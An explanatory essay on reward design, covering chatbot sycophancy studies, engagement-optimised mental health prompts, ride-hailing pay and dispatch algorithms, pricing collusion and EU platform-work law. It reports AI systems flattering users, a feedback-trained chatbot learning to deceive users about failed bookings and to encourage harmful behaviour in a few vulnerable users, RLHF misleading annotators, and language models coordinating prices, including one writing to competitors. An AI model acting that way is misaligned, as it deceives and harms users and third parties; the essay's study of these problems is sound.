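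OpenAI's own figures indicate that flattery fell with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay that quotes the new model's documentation, reports that in early A/B tests sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The essay also warns that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice. In October, OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says this update reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65–80%.

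Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But the director of the Stanford lab said GPT-5 couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first commented on the post as an account of somebody else's actions, then received the same post as a message from the user. GPT-5 found fault with the narrator in 143 of the 200 posts (71.5%) when it treated the narrator as a third person. When the narrator was the user, it withheld the criticism in about 58 of those 143 cases (40.6%). This rate ranged from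 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for a Llama model, with GPT-5 second-highest, above GPT-4o. Models rarely shifted the other way, criticizing the user after finding no fault with the same narrator as a third person.

Part of this gap may be due to the prompts rather than sycophancy. The researchers asked the models to comment on the third person's actions but gave no instruction with the user's message, so a model may have offered sympathy because it wasn't asked for a judgment. The researchers avoided this problem in a second comparison by keeping the user's message the same and adding only a note about the user's recent mood. Most models then became more sycophantic, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was 17 to 25 percentage points.

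These results suggest that GPT-5 could pass OpenAI's tests and still spare people's feelings when it should have criticised them. They don't refute OpenAI's figures, which measured something else on different conversations. The newest models in the experiment came out in 2025.

Anthropic has reported the problem too, after examining how people ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. In a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, the company says Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It describes the two subjects as exceptions.

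Commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### How flattering answers affect the people who read them

The harm done by a reward that favours flattery depends largely on whether the flattery influences users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it changes how people see their own quarrels.

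The researchers first found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also selected 2,000 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum, all cases where the community had ruled against the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

Three experiments followed. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom the Reddit community had blamed in a dilemma. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot in a live eight-turn chat. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

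| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Changing the tone made no significant difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. A company therefore can't expect to solve the problem by making its chatbot sound less warm or by labeling the replies as AI-written.

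Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Thumbs ratings and return rates would both reward such a chatbot. The harm may fall partly on someone outside the conversation, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology. That would be an externality, which the user's rating can't measure.

The effects were smaller in the live chats, which are closer to ordinary use. In those chats the researchers also couldn't check who had been at fault, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Because the experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately afterwards and did not check whether they later apologised.

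### When only a few users reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can learn to treat users who want encouragement to keep using drugs differently from those who don't. Most people asking about a drug problem presumably don't want that encouragement, but their ratings may not stop the model from giving it to the few who do.

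The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations.

Williams and colleagues at first assumed that all users gave ratings that a chatbot could exploit. In one setting, the user asked for a flight booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams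 and colleagues admit that this second setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users always had a good experience if they went ahead.

In a later experiment with therapy-like conversations, only 2% of users were set up to be exploitable. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest sensible advice.

A chatbot trained on user approval can score higher by learning which users reward harmful responses. Suppose 98 out of 100 users give one point for sound advice, and the other two give one point for encouragement to do something harmful. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 points, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns 2. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and give each what it rewards earns 100. The harm would be hard to spot, since someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance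 of seeing none from the two affected users.

Each simulated user came with a short description, which made the exploitable ones sound gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. That made them easy to recognise, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint about gullibility. Real chatbots can pick up similar clues from what people write or from stored memories.

Two remedies worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests had already failed to distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and instead steered people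 away from booking, which was harder to detect.

No real people took part in the experiment, so it can't show how many users would reward such answers or how far a company's training would go before somebody noticed. Some evidence from real ratings is consistent with the experiment's results. Meta dropped thumbs ratings as a direct reward for its AI characters partly because they favoured flattery. Wen and colleagues, whom Williams and colleagues cite, found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead human annotators about whether its answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

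### A mental health chatbot selected for next-day return

OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives to return visits. Slingshot AI has been more open about Ash, its mental health support chatbot. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team changed Ash's system prompt over eight cycles, without retraining the model, to increase the share of users who came back the next day. Users' recovery played no direct part in selecting the prompts.

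In each cycle, AI agents analysed recent conversations for patterns that seemed to put people off and wrote new prompts. Clinical experts reviewed these, and one to three candidates went into an A/B test against the current prompt for about 48 hours. Slingshot excluded any candidate that did worse on automated checks for safety or sycophancy. If any of the remaining candidates increased next-day return, it adopted the one with the largest gain.

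Choosing the largest measured gain creates a statistical problem known as the winner's curse. If three prompts are equally good, chance will make one look best, and its measured gain will overstate its real one. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

adjusted gain = μ + b × (measured gain − μ), where b = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average effect of all 19 candidates (1.02%), τ is the estimated spread of their true effects (1.88 percentage points), and s is the standard error for the winning candidate. A noisy test makes b small, which pulls the result toward the average. In the first cycle s was 5 percentage points, so b was 0.12 and a measured gain of 5.91% shrank to 1.63%.

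| Cycle | Change adopted | Measured gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial prompt from the new method | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 2 | Pacing the depth of first sessions | 2.45% | 1.48% |
| 3 | None | – | – |
| 4 | Pacing depth and avoiding jargon | 1.52% | 1.10% |
| 5 | Honesty over agreeableness | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 6 | A distinctive writing voice | 1.77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | More variety between replies | 3.09% | 1.91% |
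| 8 | "Active identity construction" | 6.53% | 2.53% |

Multiplying the measured gains together gives a total of 29.4%. The adjusted total is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Both totals are relative changes, so under the adjusted one, if 30 in 100 people had returned the next day at the start, about 34 would at the end. Only cycles 5 and 8 were convincing on their own. Slingshot kept no group of users on the original prompt throughout, so the total had to be estimated by combining separate tests.

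The prompt adopted in cycle 5 favoured honesty, and users came back more often with it, which is evidence that optimising for return does not have to produce flattery. In cycle 4, the separate check for sycophancy excluded a candidate prompt with an instruction to be brief. Its result on return was acceptable, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the existing prompt. Among the adopted prompts, the rate stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%.

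Other changes are harder to judge. The final prompt tells Ash to let the user decide how deep a conversation goes and never to suggest that a practical complaint has a deeper emotional cause. That could spare users irritating guesses about their emotions, but it could also remove questions that would have helped them even if they disliked hearing them. Measuring whether users return the next day can't distinguish between these effects.

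Zhu and colleagues defend the proxy because symptom surveys burden users, many people don't complete them, and improvement takes too long to appear in a 48-hour test. They also cite a study of Ash in which people who engaged more improved more on PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. But people who feel better may be more willing to keep using an app, which would produce the same association. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the opposite pattern. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't establish cause either, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. Slingshot could learn more by surveying a random sample of users from each group some weeks after a test, even if it kept choosing prompts by whether users return.

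People may also return because they have nowhere else to go. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. All 18 gave interviews, eight kept diaries for four weeks, seven joined one of two focus groups, and eight gave exit interviews.

Many participants had started with work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters without noticing. They valued getting immediate answers, the low cost and not being judged. Some had stopped seeing a therapist because of the price, and one couldn't afford $200 or even an online service's reduced rate. Others didn't want to burden their friends. Participants also described dependence and one-sided validation, and kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. One said they would rather have a person to talk to and wouldn't wish the situation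 on anybody.

A study of 18 people can't establish how common these experiences are, and none of the participants used a purpose-built product such as Ash. But the study suggests that some people return because they lack an alternative, which a retention figure wouldn't show.

### Whose approval counts

Thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to click, and those users can apply any standard they like. Paid annotators follow the company's instructions. Meta's annotators had to pick the more engaging reply, so they might reject a kinder or more truthful one.

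According to Williams and colleagues, annotators have one advantage: the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share, such as being unable to check a fact. When annotators disagree, standard training still combines their preferences by something close to a Borda count.

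The resulting models differ widely in how often they find fault with people. When Li and colleagues presented their 200 Reddit posts as accounts of a third person, the models found fault in between 58% (Qwen) and 94% (Claude) of them. The experiment doesn't show whether annotators caused this difference, since the models also differ in size, training data and written guidelines. But a user who asks whether to apologise may get a different answer depending on which company trained the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' benchmark has a similar limitation, because its standard of good behaviour is the vote of a Reddit community.

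A defender of thumbs ratings can reply that the ratings at least give users some control. If people like warm, affirming answers, it seems presumptuous for a company's staff or a panel of experts to overrule them. OpenAI's employees had a similar argument in 2020, when people were falling in love with companions on Replika, an app that used the company's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some staff thought this was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. When GPT-5 replaced the more affirming GPT-4o, some users complained that they had lost a friend.

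*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) gives this reply some support. The researchers used search terms related to flattery to collect 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought affirmation and found it helpful, and the researchers conclude that removing it entirely may be a mistake. Other users disliked the flattery and found ways to detect it, such as proposing a bad idea on purpose or putting the same question to another chatbot. Some wrote instructions to make ChatGPT more critical. The sample includes only people who cared enough to post, so the study can't show what most users want.

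Thumbs ratings are a flawed way for users to control a chatbot, partly because users want different things. OpenAI pools the ratings to train a model that everyone shares, so a person who wants blunt criticism may get flattery because other people liked it. A rating also approves only one answer at one moment, so someone can enjoy a compliment on a business plan and still, if asked in advance, tell the chatbot to be harsh about business plans. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the instruction is more likely than the rating to come from the considered self.

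Letting people choose a personality or write their own instructions therefore respects their wishes better than training on their clicks, and OpenAI now offers both options. It also lets people choose badly. Lonely or distressed users may be the most likely to ask for affirmation, and Li and colleagues found that the models already criticised these users less than others. Other people affected by a user's choice, such as a friend waiting for an apology, have no say in the setting.

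## Pay and prices set by learning algorithms

Ride-hailing software matches drivers with passengers, and at some companies it also sets the fare and the driver's pay. Its reward can match the company's aim exactly, at the expense of drivers or customers. If the software learns to pay drivers less, passengers still get their rides and the company's accounts show the saving as a success. By contrast, a company that rewards its chatbot for flattery may eventually hear complaints from its users.

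### Matching drivers with passengers

Sending each passenger the nearest free driver can make a shortage of drivers worse, because the nearest driver may be far away and is unavailable to others while travelling to the passenger. The American company Lyft redesigned its matching system to take account of where each trip leaves the driver. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) explains how the system works.

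The state is the driver's location and the time, together with supply and demand nearby. The action is to serve a request or stay idle. Idling earns a reward of zero, and a trip earns what the paper calls the driver's dollar earnings. In the formulas, however, the reward is the trip fare, and a fare normally includes the company's cut. The software scores each possible match as

score = r + (1 − p) × (γᵈ × V(destination) − V(current place))

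Here r is the reward, p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip and γ is the discount factor. V is the estimated amount an average driver at that place and time will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 and another earns $150, V is $225. Every few seconds, the software picks the set of matches with the highest total score.

Suppose a driver is somewhere with a V of $100. Trip A pays $20 and ends where V is $95, while trip B pays $25 and ends where V is $80. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, A scores 15 and B scores 5, so the software ranks A higher. Most drivers would do better with A too. But V describes the average driver, and one who plans to go home after the trip would earn $5 less with A.

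Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off in each region, in blocks of several hours, because the two groups in an ordinary A/B test would have shared the same pool of cars. The share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and the share of rides with five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year and adopted the system everywhere in 2021. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers also benefited, through "higher earnings opportunities", but their table of results has no figure for drivers' earnings.

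DiDi, a Chinese company that also operates abroad, reports a figure for "total driver income". *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispatcher in which the state is the driver's location and the reward is the fare. The researchers average recent fares in each area so that temporary promotions don't distort what the system learns. The score for a match is the chance that the trip goes ahead, multiplied by a weighted sum of the fare and the change in the driver's prospects, minus a penalty for things like a long pickup. They chose the weights by searching in a simulator for the values that did best on a target such as total driver income. In one city, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.01 at the end, as the system's estimates of drivers' prospects became more reliable.

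DiDi tested a limited version in five cities for two weeks, alternating it with its usual method every three hours. Total driver income rose by 1.34% on average, ranging from a gain of 1.98% in one large city to a loss of 0.74% in a smaller one. But Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues define this income as proportional to the value of completed trips, so the measure would rise with fares even if DiDi took a bigger commission.

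Total driver income also leaves out working time. Suppose a city's drivers earn $15,000 in 1,000 hours, or $15 an hour. If their total pay rises by 2% and their logged-in hours rise by 6%, they earn $15,300 in 1,060 hours, or $14.43 an hour. A company could truthfully report that driver income had risen even though hourly pay had fallen.

DiDi's later papers focus on other outcomes. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, evaluate a dispatcher on matching efficiency and user experience. *GenMatch* (2026) gives its model 140 features describing each driver, but its metrics cover whether drivers accept trips, whether the trips take place, how efficiently drivers reach passengers and the resulting transaction value. It compares its method with a conventional production system that combines the predictions for each match using a "hand-crafted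 value function", so people still choose what makes a match good.

Drivers may well have gained from these systems, since better matching means less driving without passengers. If the company takes a fixed 25% of every fare, software that maximises total fares also maximises drivers' total pay. When the company sets fares and pay separately, maximising fares may not maximise pay.

### An invented example of individual pay

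Suppose a passenger pays 20 for a trip, and the software can offer the driver 10, 12 or 14 (all numbers here are invented). The software's reward is the company's expected margin, which is the fare minus the offer, multiplied by the chance that the driver accepts.

| Offer | Chance that Ana accepts | Expected margin | Chance that Ben accepts | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
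| 12 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 0.95 | 7.6 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 5.4 | – | at most 6.0 |

The software offers Ana 12 and Ben 10 for the same trip. It has learned from Ben's past choices that he rarely turns down a low offer, perhaps because his rent is due, so it pays him less without anyone having instructed it to. From the company's point of view, the reward isn't misspecified, because the company wants margin.

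A company that cared about drivers' pay could add it to the reward with a weight w. Ana's expected pay is 9.6 at an offer of 12 and 12.6 at an offer of 14, so the software would raise her offer to 14 once w passed one third. Ben's offer would go from 10 to 12 once w passed about 0.58. Better predictions of what drivers will accept can't determine what w should be, and if pay isn't in the reward, they make it easier for the software to find the lowest offer a driver will accept.

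A longer horizon could also protect drivers if badly paid drivers quit and were hard to replace, but it would do little where new drivers were plentiful.

### Uber drivers' pay records

Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The new system set the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied the results with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. They analysed 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 by 258 drivers, who had used their legal right to request their records from Uber.

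The table compares the year before dynamic pricing began with the year after. The figures are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

| Hours counted | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to passengers and carrying them | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| The same, plus waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Much of the fall therefore came from more time spent waiting. Dividing the second row by the first suggests that the share of working time drivers spent on assigned trips fell from about 60% to 53%. Uber doesn't pay drivers to wait, so an extra driver on standby shortens passengers' waits at little cost to the company. Binns and colleagues add that cars circling for work also increase congestion and pollution, which harm the whole city.

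Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. After paying drivers, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour they spent on trips between March 2023 and October 2024, 38% more than from 2020 to early 2022.

Uber could take more money at the same average rate because its share was larger on expensive trips. Suppose two trips have fares of £10 and £30. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £2.50 and £7.50, or £10 in all. If it takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, the average of the two rates is still 25%, but Uber keeps £13.

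Pay also became harder to predict. Statistical models trained on trips from before the change predicted 2023 pay very poorly, so drivers' past experience probably became much less useful for judging which jobs were worth taking. This effect may be temporary, because a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers they studied were volunteers, who may have been unhappier with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. They also note that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, so the study can't establish how much of the fall in pay was due to dynamic pricing.

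Uber said it did not recognise the figures. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025) quotes Uber's reply that UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. The £1 billion figure has the same weakness as DiDi's measure, because total pay can rise while hourly pay falls if drivers work longer or there are more of them.

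The records also don't reveal Uber's reward, because several different rules, including a formula written by hand, could have produced similar payments. Uber says in *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* that it uses reinforcement learning to match drivers with demand, but matching is a separate decision from pay. The best hint about pay comes from Uber's chief executive, whom Binns and colleagues quote telling investors about "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" and behaviour. That sounds like the invented example of Ana and Ben, but in that example the driver who readily accepts trips gets less, whereas the drivers whose pay held up after the change tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

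### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Sellers' pricing algorithms can also learn to keep prices above the competitive level, even when each works independently. Rawat calls this algorithmic collusion. The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), a simulation of sellers who set prices by Q-learning.

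A Q-learning program keeps a table of how much it expects to earn, now and later, from each action in each state. In the main version of the simulation, two sellers each choose among 15 prices, and the state is the pair of prices they charged in the previous round. The table therefore has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × highest Q in the next state)

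The learning rate α controls how much one round changes the estimate. Each program starts by trying many prices at random, then relies more and more on the best entries in its table. The two programs can't exchange messages, and each one's reward is only its own profit.

The pricing algorithms ended up with prices well above the competitive level. In a typical setting with two sellers, they earned about 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made. That share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one of two algorithms to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both returned to high prices over the next several rounds.

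An invented example shows why such a response keeps prices up. Two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns 14 once, a gain of 4, but then both cut their prices and earn 6 each, a loss of 4 per round. With γ at 0.95, one round of low prices costs the undercutter 3.8 in discounted profit, which is less than the gain, but two rounds cost 7.4. A program that has learned to expect two rounds of retaliation will therefore keep its price high. With γ at 0.4, even an endless price war would cost only about 2.7, so undercutting would pay. A longer horizon can thus hurt the sellers' customers, even though it can help the users of a video app.

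The main objection to the simulation is that the programs learn too slowly. They needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. For a shop that changed its price every hour, that would take 97 years, and demand would change in that time. Companies could train the programs in a simulator first, but *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that the cooperation broke down when programs trained separately met in a new market, because each had adapted to the particular opponent it trained with.

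The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. The first kind reached high prices, while the second kind, given enough knowledge of demand, came close to competitive ones. Both had the same reward, so a regulator couldn't have told from the reward alone which kind would set high prices.

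German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden shifts to changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins didn't rise when only one appeared to have adopted the software. When both appeared to have adopted it, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study, and the increase took about a year to appear. One would expect a gradual rise if the programs were learning to avoid price wars, but the researchers couldn't see the software's reward or confirm that it used reinforcement learning.

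The objection about speed is weaker for language models, because their training already includes information about markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level, although the instructions specified only long-run profit as the goal and didn't mention collusion. Prices were higher when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability than when they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The wording of the seller's instructions therefore served partly as a reward function.

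In 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported a cruder case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors in a simulated vending-machine business to propose common prices. The company had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Real companies that proposed common prices to competitors would be breaking the law, but the sellers in the other simulations set their prices without writing to anyone.

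### Why competition law struggles with it

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between competitors but leaves each company free to adapt to its rivals' prices. Tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high only by watching and responding to one another, is therefore generally lawful. Prosecutors usually look for evidence of meetings or messages, and Calvano's sellers would have left none. Most businesses try to maximise profit, and an investigator who opened the sellers' code would have found a program designed to do the same for its owner.

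It's also hard to design a remedy, since a court can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning pricing programs that sustain high prices by punishing rivals who cut theirs. Regulators could test for this by simulating a rival's price cut and seeing how the program responds. However, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that prices can stay high without this punishment. If one seller uses a standard learning method and the other chooses its best response to that method, both can end up charging more than the competitive price, and the proposed test could pass both programs.

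Algorithmic pricing is easier to challenge legally when competitors use the same supplier. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases, which it used to help them avoid competing. The case rested on this alleged sharing of confidential information through one company, which a court can treat much like an agreement, rather than on the use of reinforcement learning.

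Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents, train its models on private data only if it is at least twelve months old, and change features that discouraged rent cuts. It would also accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Landlords could still use the software to seek the most profitable rent.

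Two new state laws also focus on shared tools. New York's, in force since December 2025, prohibits landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. California's, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm", one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others into following the algorithm's recommended price, and it makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive the early stages. The laws fit the RealPage allegations much better than they fit Calvano's experiment, because two shops that each trained their own program on public prices would probably fall outside both laws.

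### Drivers' rights to data and explanations

Drivers in Europe can already use data protection law, as those in the Uber study did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted several demands from drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. It treated automated matching and fare-setting as decisions that significantly affected drivers, and ordered the companies to explain the main factors behind them. It also found that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic, and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding an explanation. A lower court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully in the cases of two dismissed drivers.

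The EU's Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit score. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, clearly enough for that person to understand them. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result. Ben might therefore learn that accepting low offers in the past reduced his pay, without learning that the software maximised margin.

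The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes further. Its text on EUR-Lex warns that unregulated algorithms can increase imbalances of power and make decisions opaque. The Directive presumes that people are employees if the platform directs and controls their work. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, platforms must tell workers about automated management systems by their first working day and again when a change could affect their working conditions. Qualified staff must be able to overturn automated decisions, and every two years platforms must evaluate whether the systems distort pay or access to work. The Directive also forbids processing data on workers' emotional state. The Brussels Times reports that workers can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

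Human Rights Watch notes that platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system. This requirement could matter a good deal, because ETUC (2026), the European confederation of trade unions, says platforms in many countries refuse to engage constructively with unions. Drivers who can't get a meeting sometimes take coordinated action instead, such as logging off together.

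EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Published counts differ partly because of their dates. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported on 27 October that no country had fully implemented the Directive. Human Rights Watch counted three in late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) and the Hungarian news site 444, both relying on the same EUobserver report, add Lithuania, which makes four at the deadline. It is unclear from these reports whether Lithuania acted in the final days or Human Rights Watch had left it out for another reason.

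Some other countries already had part of what the Directive requires. According to 444, Malta and Cyprus had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* says Spain had introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023. But eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch.

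The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in putting a directive into national law. Until a government passes that law, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Even in countries with a new law, the presumption of employment applies to existing contracts only from 2 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

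### Whether these rights reach the reward

Suppose Ben learns that Ana got 12 for the same trip and uses these rights to ask for a human review of his offer of 10. The reviewer checks the data and finds no mistake, because Ben usually accepts 10 and that offer gives the company the highest expected margin. The reviewer may have the authority to raise this payment, but the software will calculate Ben's next offer in the same way.

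The right to information comes closer to revealing the reward, because the Directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of an automated decision and their relative importance. Ben could learn that his acceptance history counts heavily and that distance counts less. That would help him decide whether to turn down more offers, although a few refusals might cost him a day's pay before the software adjusted. But a list of inputs doesn't identify the goal, since a company trying to complete as many trips as possible within a fixed budget might use the same inputs as one trying to maximise its margin.

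The two-yearly evaluation covers more than a single decision. If it showed a high risk of discrimination, the platform would have to take steps to prevent it, which could include changing or withdrawing the system. That might help Ben if the people who accept low offers were mostly migrants or women. If they were simply short of money, the evaluation might show nothing that legally counts as discrimination. A separate article limits how a company may pursue its objective by forbidding automated systems that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. It protects only people in an employment relationship, so Ben might first have to prove that he is in one.

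Consultation is the closest workers get to influencing the objective. Before the company starts to set pay this way, Ben's representatives could ask what the software maximises and propose that drivers' hourly earnings count too. The company must listen to the proposal but doesn't have to agree to it. The Directive also lets the representatives call on an expert, and the platform must pay for this if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

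Ordinary wage rules could change the outcome without anyone having to find out what the software's reward is. If the law set a minimum of 12 for this trip, the software would offer 12 to both Ana and Ben, because 14 would still give the company a lower margin. Minimum wages normally apply by the hour, so their effect depends largely on which hours count. Human Rights Watch wants national laws to guarantee pay for all working time, including the time drivers spend waiting for orders. A company that had to pay for waiting time would have its own reason to count idle drivers as a cost in the software's reward.

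## Why companies control the definition of success, and what competition corrects

The Platform Work Directive's duty to consult covers only platform workers, so it doesn't require companies to consult anyone about the rewards they set for feeds and chatbots. A common defence of leaving the choice to companies is that one that picks a bad reward will lose its users to competitors.

### Filling the gaps in a reward

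No reward covers every situation, so somebody has to decide what happens in the rest. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, traces the gaps in rewards to much the same causes as the gaps in contracts. Designers can't foresee everything, and adding detail costs money. There are some goals that known methods can't teach a system. Designers may also deliberately release an unfinished reward, planning to revise it once they see the results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

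"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that earns reward for each box it carries across a room. It trained in an empty room, and when a vase later stands in its path, it knocks the vase over because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to her contract, so she knows that she might have to pay for the damage or lose the job, and she would probably feel bad about it.

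Adding "don't break things" to the robot's reward wouldn't solve the problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need at once, which would matter more than the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution would need a way for the system to consult outside norms, as the worker does.

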